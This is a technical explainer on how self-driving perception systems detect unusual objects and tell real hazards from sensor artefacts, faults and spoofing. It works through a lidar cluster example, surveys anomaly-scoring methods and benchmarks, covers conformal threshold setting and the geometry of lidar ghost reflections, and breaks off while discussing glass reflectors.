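# Diagnosing and Explaining Unusual Detections in Machine Perception

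## How a machine perceives, and the possible causes of an unusual detection

A car, aircraft, ship or spacecraft that steers itself depends on a perception system, which consists of sensors and the software that turns their raw measurements into a list of objects and free space. Sometimes this system reports an object that it cannot account for. This is an example of an anomaly, which is any observation that departs from the system's training data or predictions, whatever the cause. The object may be real, or the signal may come from a defective sensor, weather, a reflection or an attacker. Diagnosis means finding the cause, often within about a second. Dismissing a real signal or trusting a false one can have serious consequences. The Japanese lunar lander Hakuto-R crashed in April 2023 after its software rejected a correct altitude reading as implausible.

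Most of the research concerns road vehicles, so this example uses a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its lidar, a laser scanner that sweeps the scene ten times a second, returns a small cluster of points 60 m ahead in the car's lane. The camera covers the same stretch of road but detects nothing. The cluster may be a dark strip of tyre, or it may be a ghost object, which is an echo from a real object that appears where there is nothing.

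Tyres are common road debris. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, in *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), combined a reading of 901 Michigan police reports with national crash databases and estimated that debris played a part in about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States from 2018 to 2023, with 72 deaths a year. Vehicle parts were the largest category of debris (28.8% of crashes), and the overwhelming majority of those parts were tyres. In another 20.6% of crashes, police never identified the object. Crashes that followed an attempt to avoid an object accounted for about 11% of the total but 49% of the deaths. The figures exclude drivers who swerved without crashing, so they do not prove that hitting debris is safer, but they do show that reacting to an object is itself dangerous.

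### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that reaches each pixel. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022) note in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* that it has the finest resolution of the three main sensors but does not measure depth accurately. Software therefore has to estimate distance from the geometry of the picture. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view, a strip of tyre 1 m wide and 20 cm high covers roughly 28 pixels by 6 at 60 m, and those pixels show dark rubber against dark asphalt. Poor light makes such objects even harder to detect. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that Elon Musk has said hard-to-see pets limit Tesla's robotaxi service after dark.

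Lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light, typically at 905 or 1,550 nanometres, and times the echo. For an object at 60 m, the round trip takes 400 billionths of a second. Each echo becomes a point with a direction, a distance and a strength, and the points of one sweep form a point cloud. Dark surfaces return little light. According to *Unsettled Topics Concerning Coating Detection by LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, a report on car paint, dark colours can absorb up to 95% of the laser light. The cloud also thins with distance. If neighbouring beams lie 0.2 degrees apart, they are 21 cm apart at 60 m, and about five of them hit the strip of tyre, in a single row.

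Field recordings support this. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) placed objects such as a computer monitor on quiet roads and drove towards them with a 128-beam lidar. A typical object returned fewer than 50 points and stood less than a metre high. They scored their detection software only on objects within 50 m, because the older data they used for training had no labels beyond that distance. Their test would therefore have excluded the cluster at 60 m.

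An ordinary pulsed lidar measures position, so software must compare several sweeps to work out speed. A newer type, frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar, needs only one sweep to measure both each point's position and how fast it is approaching or receding. The dataset *AevaScenes* (2026) illustrates this with recordings from FMCW sensors. The car in the example has a pulsed lidar.

Radar transmits radio waves, in cars usually at 77 to 79 GHz, and measures the distance, angle and radial velocity of whatever reflects them. Radial velocity is the speed along the line of sight. Radar measures it through the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that motion produces. At 77 GHz, an object closing at 20 m/s shifts the echo by about 10 kHz. *RaMOD* (2026), a method for finding moving objects with radar, relies on this direct measurement and on radar's robustness in darkness and bad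 weather. Radar has lower spatial resolution than lidar and cameras, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, notes that metal reflects radar strongly while wood is virtually transparent to it. A tyre is rubber with steel cords inside, so it is hard to predict what echo a torn strip would return. Velocity does not distinguish a tyre lying on the road from the road itself, because both approach a car travelling at 20 m/s at the same speed.

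### From measurement to manoeuvre

According to *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), driving software usually has four stages (sensing, perception, planning and control), and perception consists of detection, tracking and prediction. The lidar cluster passes through them in order.

The first stage is the detector, which groups neighbouring points, draws a box around them, and attaches a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The result is a detection, which is a report from one sensor at one moment that something is at a given place. Many detectors are closed-set, meaning they can output only the classes in their training data. A closed-set detector with no class for a strip of tyre will either assign the points to a familiar class or drop them.

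The tracker then links detections over time. It predicts where the next detection should fall from the cluster's position and the car's motion. If the car moves 2 m closer to a stationary object at 60 m between sweeps, the object should next appear at 58 m. If a detection falls close to the prediction, the tracker links it to the earlier ones and corrects its estimate. The resulting series of detections is called a track.

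Fusion combines data from the sensors. In late fusion, each sensor produces its own detections and the software then merges the lists. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) works this way with cameras, lidars and radars, and its tracker corrects for the age of each detection. Without that correction, a detection 0.1 s old would be 2 m out of place at 20 m/s. A merging rule that requires two sensors to agree removes the cluster at this point, while a rule that accepts one sensor keeps it. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) observe in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fusion may also compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor is at fault.

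The remaining objects go to prediction, which estimates where each will move, and then to the planner, which computes a path and speed for the controller to carry out. Errors pass through the same stages, so a false detection becomes a false track and finally makes the vehicle brake. Some developers, including Wayve and NVIDIA, have moved towards end-to-end systems that map sensor data directly to a planned path. These avoid losing information between modules, but they lack the explicit lists of objects that Stratil and colleagues value for explanation and validation. This makes diagnosis harder, since there may be no intermediate detection to examine.

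### Six possible causes

The cluster could have any of six causes.

| Cause | Meaning | How it could produce the cluster at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar object misread | The object is real and of a known kind, but the software gets its class, size or place wrong | A slight rise in the road surface passes for an obstacle |
| Unfamiliar real object | The object is real but out-of-distribution, that is, unlike the model's training data | A torn strip of tyre lies in the lane |
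| Artefact | The signal looks like an object but comes from optics, reflection, weather or interference, while the sensor works as built | A reflected echo creates a ghost object |
| Sensor defect | The sensor itself has a fault | A worn photodetector adds spurious points |
| Software or calibration fault | The processing, or a stored value such as a sensor's mounting angle, is wrong | An error of two degrees shifts a roadside post 2 m sideways, into the lane |
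| Deliberate deception | Someone manipulates the scene, the signal or the data | An attacker fires laser pulses timed to imitate an echo |

Published classifications divide the causes differently. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, the last being combinations such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. Their scheme does not cover the trained model, so it leaves out misread and unfamiliar objects, and it has no category for attacks. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, include cyber-attacks alongside faulty vehicle components, failure to cope with the surroundings, and faulty or badly designed sensors. *What Does Really Count* (2023) describes an earlier scheme with a separate layer for cases caused by software malfunctions.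 Some boundaries between categories are a matter of convention. For example, a lidar knocked askew in its mount counts as a sensor defect in the table, but Possenti and colleagues class misalignment as a calibration fault.

An unfamiliar object is a different problem from a faulty sensor. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman stress in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that a neural network can fail on a novel input while every component works correctly, which a conventional hardware check would never reveal. A worn photodetector needs repair in a workshop, while an unfamiliar object needs an immediate driving response. Separate standards also apply: ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design falls short of the situation, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity.

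### Why an alarm does not name the cause

Zhao and colleagues describe diagnosis as a search for a function s = f(a) that returns the source s of a symptom a in the data. No simple function of this kind exists, because one symptom can have several sources, and the symptom alone is usually not enough to identify the right one.

An anomaly detector typically computes a score for how far an observation lies from normal data and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. Five low, weak points in an empty lane may receive the same score whether they came from rubber or a stray reflection, because the score measures only how unusual they are. If the camera detects nothing, the lane may be empty, an object may have too little contrast to register, or glare or dirt on the lens may be hiding it. To tell these explanations apart, the system also needs knowledge of how each cause behaves, or another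 measurement that would differ between them.

The absence of an alarm does not mean that every object in view is familiar, either. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to assign unknown objects to familiar classes with high confidence. If the software confidently labels a strip of tyre as road, the anomaly detector raises no alarm.

### False alarms and misses

Two kinds of error matter to the driver. A false alarm is a detection or warning when there is no real hazard, and a miss is a real hazard that the system fails to report or rejects. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that, in traffic, false alarms lead to phantom braking and misses lead to a failure to react. In the best-known example of a miss, an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian with a bicycle in 2018 after failing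 to detect and track her correctly.

Misses and false alarms depend on the same threshold, so reducing one tends to raise the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector's scores for empty road follow a bell curve around 0 and its scores for real objects follow one around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the system misses 16% of real objects and raises a false alarm on 16% of empty patches. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts false alarms to about 2% but increases misses to 50%. Lowering both requires better evidence, which moves the two curves apart. If real objects scored around 3, a threshold of 1.5 would bring both errors down to about 7%.

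Even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms. A lidar with ten sweeps a second completes 36,000 in an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 sweeps would mean three or four an hour. This is a reason to set the detection threshold high, but a high threshold also discards faint clusters from real objects, such as a tyre.

### The time available

Gathering more evidence takes time, and the car's braking distance limits how much is available. A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 m/s and 6 m/s², which is firm braking, that is 400/12, or 33.3 m. The cluster is 60 m away, so the car can travel another 26.7 m before it must begin to brake, which takes 1.33 s at 20 m/s. Processing and the build-up of brake pressure take perhaps 0.3 s of that, leaving about 1 s, or ten lidar frames, for diagnosis. The system must decide while the object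 is still some 39 m away, and even then the car stops with no gap between its bumper and the tyre.

Vassilev and colleagues supply figures for checking these assumptions. They calculate stopping distance as reaction distance plus braking distance, with a braking distance of s²/(250f), where s is the speed in km/h and f is the friction between tyre and road. For dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the formula gives 27.6 m at 72 km/h, so 33.3 m is slightly cautious. For the wet asphalt in their example (f = 0.25), it gives 83 m, and the car could not stop in time even if it braked at the first echo. They also cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 s for automated vehicles, with a standard deviation of 0.54 s. An average reaction fits within the 1.33 s, but a reaction one standard deviation slower does not.

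The margin shrinks quickly as speed rises, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), braking takes 52 m and the 0.3 s delay adds another 7.5 m. That leaves less than half a metre of the original 60 m, which is too little to wait for another sweep.

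## Noticing that a detection is unusual

The anomaly score that triggers an alarm can be assigned to a pixel, a lidar point, a whole image or a track. Developers rarely have examples of the objects they most want to detect, so most scores measure distance from normal data rather than resemblance to known hazards.

### Confidence and energy

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

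p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest anomaly score is 1 − max p_k, which is high when even the most likely class has a low probability. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, is a similar score that rises when the probability is spread over many classes.

Both scores share a weakness of softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network must divide all the probability among road, car and pedestrian, with no "none of these" class. An ordinary patch of asphalt gives logits of 12, 8 and 7. A strip of tyre, which was absent from the training data, gives 4, 0 and −1. The tyre provides much weaker evidence for every class, but the differences between its logits are the same, so the network labels both patches "road" with a probability of 97.6%.

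The energy score keeps the absolute size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy score is −12.02 for the asphalt and −4.02 for the tyre, so a threshold of −8 separates them. The largest logit alone, 12 for the asphalt and 4 for the tyre, gives nearly the same separation.

Energy also fails when an unfamiliar input produces large logits. Suppose a network has two classes, road and car, and the road logit equals the darkness of the patch while the car logit is always 0. The network assigns asphalt of darkness 1 a 73% probability of being road and an energy of −1.31. It assigns rubber of darkness 5, which is darker than anything in the training data, a 99.3% probability of being road and an energy of −5.01. The rubber therefore looks more normal than the asphalt by either score. This happens because training fixed only the boundary between road and car, and the rubber lies far from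 that boundary on the road side.

### Distance from familiar features

Before the last layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers, the feature vector f. The training examples of class c form a cloud of such vectors with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary. The Mahalanobis distance from the cloud is

D_c = √[(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)]

and the anomaly score is the smallest D_c over all classes. The covariance puts each deviation in units of normal variation. If brightness has a standard deviation of 1 and texture one of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated, an input 2 units off in brightness lies at distance 2, while an input 1 unit off in texture lies at distance 10. The very dark rubber now gets a high score, because it is far from the mean for road whichever side of the boundary it is on.

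The method assumes each cloud is roughly bell-shaped. It also needs features that preserve the difference to be detected. A network that learned to tell roads from cars may give rubber and asphalt nearly the same features, and then no distance measure can separate them.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an input x into a few numbers and rebuilds it as x̂. The anomaly score is the error ‖x − x̂‖². Developers train the autoencoder only on normal scenes, hoping it will rebuild unfamiliar objects badly, but it often rebuilds them well. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an established problem, in which autoencoders generalise beyond their training data and reproduce anomalous regions with surprisingly low error. For example, an autoencoder can rebuild a strip of tyre well because its edges and dark patches also occur in normal scenes.

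One remedy is to train the network to reconstruct road surface well and everything else badly. Bogdoll and colleagues describe JSR-Net, which does this and then combines the reconstruction error with the output of a segmentation network. Another remedy is to reconstruct a network's features instead of the pixels.

### Masks that leave an object uncovered

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and road anomaly segmentation marks the pixels that belong to no known class. Recent methods mostly start from mask-based networks such as Mask2Former, which outputs about 100 masks per image. Mask i has a value m_i between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and a probability c_ik of belonging to class k. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, combine them as

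P_k = Σ_i c_ik m_i, with anomaly score S = 1 − max_k P_k

The mask values at a pixel don't have to add up to one, so a pixel can have low values in every mask. If the road mask has a value of 0.97 on asphalt and a 98% probability of being road, the score there is about 0.05. If the same mask drops to 0.15 over the tyre, leaving a hole that no other mask covers, the score there is about 0.85.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) looks for such holes directly. The software fills in the outline of the road and subtracts the road mask, which leaves the gaps. A vision-language model then compares each gap with text labels for the known classes, and the software discards the gap if a known class scores above 0.8. The method needs no retraining, but it relies on the observation that the network's 20th mask always covers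 the road. With a different network, someone would have to find the right mask again.

All of these scores respond mainly to unfamiliar appearance. But a traffic cone that is harmless at the roadside is dangerous in the lane, even though it looks the same. Mu and colleagues therefore cut familiar objects out of street scenes and pasted them onto the road to make more than 6,000 training images in which only the object's position was wrong.

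### Results on camera images

Three measures recur in the results:

- AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%.
- Average precision (AP) is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous, averaged over thresholds.
- FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Lower is better.

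Yan and Elger list results for each family of scores on RoadAnomaly21, part of the benchmark SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC). Average precision is 40.4% for softmax confidence, 22.5% for Mahalanobis distance, 53.1% for an energy method, 68.8% for a reconstruction method and 94.1% for Maskomaly, a mask-based method. The ranking is more informative than the exact gaps, because the methods also differ in their underlying networks and training, and the validation set has only ten images.

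He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, tried to reduce false alarms on normal background such as sky and trees. Their system, VL-Anomaly, computes

S = 1 − max_k (0.7 S_conf + 0.2 S_text + 0.1 S_img)

where S_conf is the mask confidence for class k, S_text is the similarity between the local image features and a text description of the class, and S_img is the similarity between the whole image and that description. They compared it with Mask2Anomaly, the mask-based method on which they built it. All five test sets treat an object as anomalous if it falls outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, but they contain different kinds of object.

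| Dataset | Anomalies it contains | Validation images | Mask2Anomaly: AP / FPR95 (%) | VL-Anomaly: AP / FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | Animals, rocks and debris in internet photographs | 60 | 79.7 / 13.2 | 79.2 / 12.9 |
| SMIYC RoadAnomaly21 | Varied, often conspicuous objects in internet photographs | 10 | 88.7 / 14.6 | 95.1 / 3.5 |
| SMIYC RoadObstacle21 | Small hazards on the road, some at night or in bad weather | 30 | 93.3 / 0.2 | 91.0 / 0.6 |
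| Fishyscapes Static | Unrelated objects overlaid on Cityscapes images | 30 | 90.4 / 1.9 | 90.7 / 2.3 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Small real objects on the road | 100 | 46.0 / 4.4 | 69.5 / 8.4 |

The gain is uneven. FPR95 is worse on three of the five sets, and on Lost & Found it nearly doubles even though average precision rises by 23.5 points. The clearest anomalies there stand out better, but detecting the hardest ones produces more false alarms. The large improvement on RoadAnomaly21 is doubtful. He and colleagues had labels only for the validation images, yet their Mask2Anomaly figures for both SMIYC sets match those Mu and colleagues report for the hidden test images, so the two columns may be for different images. He and colleagues also acknowledge they adjusted the three weights by hand using several datasets.

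Mu and colleagues report better figures for LARAD on most of these benchmarks. Its average precision is 94.1% and its FPR95 is 4.0% on RoadAnomaly, and the figures are 96.6% and 2.5% on the hidden RoadAnomaly21 images. On Lost & Found, they are only 77.8% and 11.6%, against 93.6% and 0.5% for PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute the gap to LARAD's reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. This weakness matters for the car in the example, since the tyre covers only about 28 by 6 pixels at 60 m.

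Even with a low FPR95, many pixels are wrongly flagged. VL-Anomaly's 0.6% on RoadObstacle21 would be about 12,000 pixels in a full 1,920 by 1,080 image, while the tyre covers 168. Speed is also a constraint. VL-Anomaly processes 6.7 images a second, so the car travels 3 m between results and gets six or seven in the second available for diagnosis. LARAD processes nearly 14 a second, but on a faster graphics card.

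Genilotti and colleagues tested eight methods from industrial inspection, where software learns what a good product looks like and flags deviations. They used AnoVox, a synthetic dataset made with the driving simulator CARLA. Here an anomaly is an object placed on the road where it could endanger road users. Their version has 1,850 camera frames from ten scenes, and about 14.8% of the frames contain an anomaly. They trained all the methods on normal frames only. The table gives the results with DeiT-Small, one of four networks they tried for extracting features. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

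| Method | What raises the score | F1, whole image | AP, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | Low probability under a learned distribution | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| PatchCore | Distance to the nearest stored normal patch | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Dinomaly | Error in rebuilding features | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| PaDiM | Mahalanobis distance at each image position | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| RD4AD | Error in rebuilding features | 0.82 | 0.17 |
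| STFPM | Disagreement between a "teacher" and a "student" network | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| CFA | Distance from adapted normal features | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| SuperSimpleNet | Resemblance to artificial anomalies in feature space | 0.38 | 0.01 |

Recognising that a frame is unusual was much easier than finding the unusual part. PatchCore is nearly perfect on whole frames and almost useless on pixels. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its stored patches having no record of position. An alarm without a location would be little help to the car, because the software could not determine whether it concerned the lidar cluster or something on the pavement. The feature network also matters. CFA's pixel score rises from 0.47 to 0.68 with a larger network, WideResNet-50.

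The F1 figures are somewhat inflated because Genilotti and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test frames themselves. Dinomaly, their best method for locating anomalies, tended to miss distant or tiny objects and produced faulty maps on bends. A small version of Dinomaly had the same pixel score of 0.66 and took only 19 milliseconds per image on an ordinary Intel i5 processor.

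### Lidar points

The same scores can be applied to lidar points instead of pixels, but the results are considerably worse. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,661 lidar frames with matching camera images in clear and cloudy weather, at night, and in rain and snow. They count an object as an anomaly if it is outside 19 known classes and lies on or immediately beside the drivable surface. Their examples include ladders, shopping carts, cardboard boxes and wooden boards.

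No score computed from a classifier's output was best for every network tested. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 79% with one network and 26% with another. A value below 50% means that the score usually ranks anomalies as more normal than the road, as in the rubber example. A score that measures rejection by every known class reached 90% with one network and 51% with another. Adding a camera did not reliably help. With camera images, one network recognised familiar classes far better in normal scenes, but its AUROC for anomalies fell for all five scores.

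The best overall result came from LIDO, a lidar method introduced by Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*. During training, LIDO builds a prototype, or typical feature vector, for each class. Its score for a point is the average of two parts. The first is the point's distance from the nearest prototype multiplied by the point's entropy. The second is max(0, 1 − ‖f′‖²/r), where f′ is a second feature vector and r is a constant. Training pushes the squared length of f′ above r for known classes, so a short vector suggests an unknown object.

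On the real recordings by Nekrasov and colleagues, LIDO had an average precision of 15.0% and an FPR95 of 34.3%, compared with 5.2% and 58.1% for the next best method, which measures disagreement among three networks. Mosco and colleagues also inserted computer models of objects into older lidar scans. On the sparsest of these scans, from a 32-beam sensor, the three-network method did better than LIDO but took at least 287 milliseconds per scan, compared with 38 for LIDO.

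In DriveOSS, LIDO flags 32.7% of normal points when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous ones (FPR95). The test frames average about 308 anomalous points each. In a scan of 100,000 points with 300 anomalous ones, catching 285 of them would mean also flagging about 32,600 normal points, so fewer than 1% of the flagged points would be anomalous. Grouping points into objects and comparing several sweeps would remove some of the false positives, but Yan and colleagues tested only single frames.

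### Object tracks

A detected object can look normal in each frame and still move oddly. Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, look for such cases in the perception system's tracks, which list each object's position, speed and heading twice a second. An encoder network turns each track into an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises it, and a standard outlier detector checks whether the embedding lies apart from those of normal tracks.

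The encoder learns without labels, using a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The software hides four time steps of a track, and a second network predicts their embeddings from the remaining steps. Predicting embeddings instead of exact positions and speeds lets the encoder ignore irrelevant detail.

No public dataset has labelled anomalies at this level, so Fertig and colleagues made their own. They copied 3,841 test tracks from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, and added an error of about 5 m/s to the speed at one time step in each copy. These errors simulate sporadic faults in a sensor or tracker. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.594 for the same outlier detector on the raw tracks. It caught 23.4% of the altered tracks with a threshold that flags 1% of normal tracks, and 52.9% with one that flags 5%.

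The embeddings do not always help. When the outlier detector was a Gaussian mixture model instead, the raw tracks did slightly better at the 1% limit (14.8% against 11.4%). Fertig and colleagues did not compare the monitor with a simple check of speed against change in position, which might catch many of the same errors. The method is also too slow for the cluster in the lane, because it needs at least eight time steps (3.5 s at two steps per second) and the car has about 1 s. Fertig and colleagues intend it mainly for collecting unusual cases for engineers to analyse later.

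### Setting the alarm threshold

A raw score of 0.85 has no fixed meaning, since another network might give the same object 0.3. Conformal prediction turns any score into a p-value by comparing it with scores from normal data that played no part in training. With n of these calibration scores,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

Suppose n = 999 and the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. The system raises an alarm when p ≤ 0.01, which means that at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. The new score must therefore exceed a threshold equal to the tenth-highest calibration score. If four calibration scores are at least as high as the cluster's, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the system raises an alarm. If 14 calibration scores are at least that high, p is 1.5% and the system doesn't raise one.

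If the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten, whatever the shape of the score distribution. This 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 scores, the true rate typically differs from it by about 0.3 percentage points. With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 scores.

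The guarantee covers only false alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) stresses that it comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. Even random scores would satisfy a 1% limit, but they would catch only 1% of real anomalies. A 1% limit per lidar point allows about 1,000 false points in a scan of 100,000, so a developer who wants a limit per scan should calibrate on the highest score in each scan.

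The argument also requires exchangeability, meaning that the scores would be just as probable in any other order. Successive video frames usually violate this assumption. A car travelling at 20 m/s and recording ten frames a second moves only 2 m between frames, so each frame shows almost the same road as the one before. If a shadow raises the score in one frame, it will probably raise it in the next. A set of 999 consecutive frames covers about 100 seconds and 2 km of one road in one kind of light, so it contains far fewer than 999 independent examples. If the car then enters a tunnel or it starts to rain, the scores may shift together and the false-alarm rate can rise far above 1%. Even if the long-run rate stays at 1%, the alarms tend to come in bursts.

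One way around the problem is to calibrate on whole journeys. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots, using complete successful runs and a threshold that varies during a run. The limit then applies to the share of successful runs that contain any false alarm. For a car, a developer could record the highest score in each of 999 uneventful drives and set the threshold at the tenth-highest of those scores. This allows for dependence between frames, but it raises the threshold, so the system misses more unusual detections. The recorded drives must also resemble future drives.

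Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) uses a weighted quantile of the reference scores so that the alarm rate can stay steady when conditions change. In a car, this could hide a slow fault such as dirt building up on a lens, because the threshold may adjust until the dirty images count as normal.

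### Whether the world or the sensor is unusual

A low p-value means an input is rare among normal data, but the cause may be on the road or in the measurement. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a lidar score that measures how much a scan differs from scans taken without rain. In simulated driving, the score's correlation with rain intensity was as high as 0.82, although the rain had put no new object on the road. By contrast, the camera was working properly when LARAD wrongly flagged distant, harmless mountains because its training scenes had contained nothing like them.

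Tracks are just as ambiguous. Fertig and colleagues used a 5 m/s jump in speed to represent a sensor or tracker error, but a collision could change a real vehicle's speed by the same amount within half a second.

Current benchmarks do little to test whether a score distinguishes these causes. Yan and colleagues excluded noisy lidar returns from their evaluation, so DriveOSS would not penalize a detector that gave every stray reflection the same high score as a fallen ladder.

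## Listing the artefacts that can look like an object

An artefact arises in a working sensor when light or radio waves reach it by an unusual route. The route affects where the false object appears, how strong its signal is and how it changes from frame to frame. To use this evidence, the software needs a list of the artefacts each sensor can produce, with the signature of each.

### Camera artefacts

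Lens flare occurs when light from the sun or a headlamp reflects between the glass surfaces inside the lens. Some of the light spreads across the image as a pale haze, and some forms bright spots that a detector can mistake for lamps or signs. In an ordinary lens, the spots lie on a straight line through the light source and the centre of the image. If a headlamp is 400 pixels to the right of the centre and 200 above it, a spot 200 pixels to the left and 100 below fits the pattern.

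Reflections of the dashboard in the windscreen stay in the same pixels while the scene moves past. So does a water droplet on the glass, which appears as a blurred disc because it is too close to be in focus. A real object in the lane grows in the image as the car approaches.

A shadow can look like a dark object lying on the road. Close up, it can be recognised because the texture of the asphalt continues through it and it has no height. These clues are weak at 60 m, where even the strip of tyre is only six pixels high. Lidar is immune to this error because it supplies its own light.

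Many LED lamps and signs flicker too fast for the eye to notice. Suppose a brake light flashes 100 times a second and is lit for 2 ms of each 10 ms cycle. A 1 ms exposure captures none of its light 70% of the time. At 30 frames a second, successive exposures fall a third of a cycle apart, so the lamp usually appears lit in one frame out of three, and the software may mistake a steady brake light for a blinking one. An exposure longer than 8 ms always captures some of the light, which distinguishes this artefact from a lamp that blinks slowly.

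None of these effects can add points to a lidar scan. Some of them might explain why the camera missed an object, but only something that affects the lidar can explain the cluster at 60 m.

### Stray lidar points

Road signs and number plates have coatings that send light back to its source. The echo can be strong enough to spill over into neighbouring measurements, an effect called blooming. The sensor then records a halo of false points around the sign, at nearly the same distance as the sign. Blooming could explain the cluster only if there were a very bright reflector about 60 m away in nearly the same direction, such as a marker post at the edge of the lane.

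Steam, spray and snow reflect part of a laser pulse and let the rest through, so one pulse may produce a weak echo from the droplets or flakes and a later one from the road or a vehicle behind them. A solid object wider than the beam blocks the whole beam, so there is no later echo. A second echo therefore suggests steam, spray or snow, but it is not conclusive, because a beam that clips the edge of a solid object can also return two echoes. Snowflakes and spray usually give scattered points that change from sweep to sweep, but a plume of exhaust steam can hold together long enough to resemble a solid object.

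Another lidar can also cause false points if its pulse arrives while the sensor is waiting for an echo. The sensor converts the arrival time into a distance, which is arbitrary because the two devices are not synchronised. If false distances are independent and spread evenly over 200 m, the chance that four more false points fall within half a metre of the first is (1/200)⁴, or less than one in a billion. Five neighbouring points at 60 m are therefore very unlikely to be random interference.

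### The geometry of a ghost object

Mirror reflections are harder to dismiss because they produce compact, well-shaped objects. A pulse hits a reflecting surface, travels on to a real object and returns by the same route. The lidar knows only the direction in which it sent the pulse and the total travel time, so it places the object straight ahead along the original beam, behind the reflector. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, give the position of the ghost q′ as

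q′ = q − 2[(q − m)·n] n

where q is the position of the real object, m is any point on the reflecting plane and n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The term in square brackets is the object's distance from the plane, so the formula moves the object through the plane to an equal distance on the other side. The same formula turns a ghost back into its real twin.

Suppose the cluster is at (60, 0), which is 60 m ahead and 0 m to the side, and a glass pane crosses the line of sight at (40, 0) with n = (0.8, 0.6). The cluster is 20 × 0.8 = 16 m behind the plane. Its twin should be at (60, 0) − 32 × (0.8, 0.6) = (34.4, −19.2), which is 34.4 m ahead and 19.2 m to the right. The path is 40 m to the glass plus 20 m from the glass to the twin, which matches the cluster's distance of 60 m. If the lidar detects a similar object at the twin's position, the ghost explanation becomes much more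 likely. If that position is in view and empty, this pane did not produce the cluster.

Geometry also limits where a ghost can appear, because the line of sight to a lidar ghost must cross the reflector. A shop window beside a straight road therefore cannot produce a ghost in the lane ahead, although a window on the inside of a bend can, because the line of sight to the lane beyond passes through the building. On a straight, clear lane the only likely reflector is a puddle, and its ghosts appear below the road. With a lidar 1.8 m above the ground and a puddle 40 m away, a ghost 60 m ahead would appear 90 cm below the surface, so a puddle reflection does not explain a cluster resting on the asphalt.

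The car's movement doesn't necessarily reveal a ghost. The formula does not contain the car's position, so the ghost of a parked vehicle reflected in a fixed window stays at one point on the map as the car approaches, just as a real object would. It disappears only when the line of sight to it no longer crosses the glass.

### Searching for the glass and the real twin

The software has to find the reflector before it can use this geometry, and glass is difficult for lidar to detect. *GRAR* (Shao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that many modern buildings have low-emissivity glass, with a coating that transmits visible light but strongly reflects the near-infrared light lidars use. A window that is transparent to a camera can therefore act as a mirror for a lidar. Some of the pulse still passes through and returns from objects indoors, so real and mirrored points mix behind the glass, while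 the pane itself often returns few points or none.

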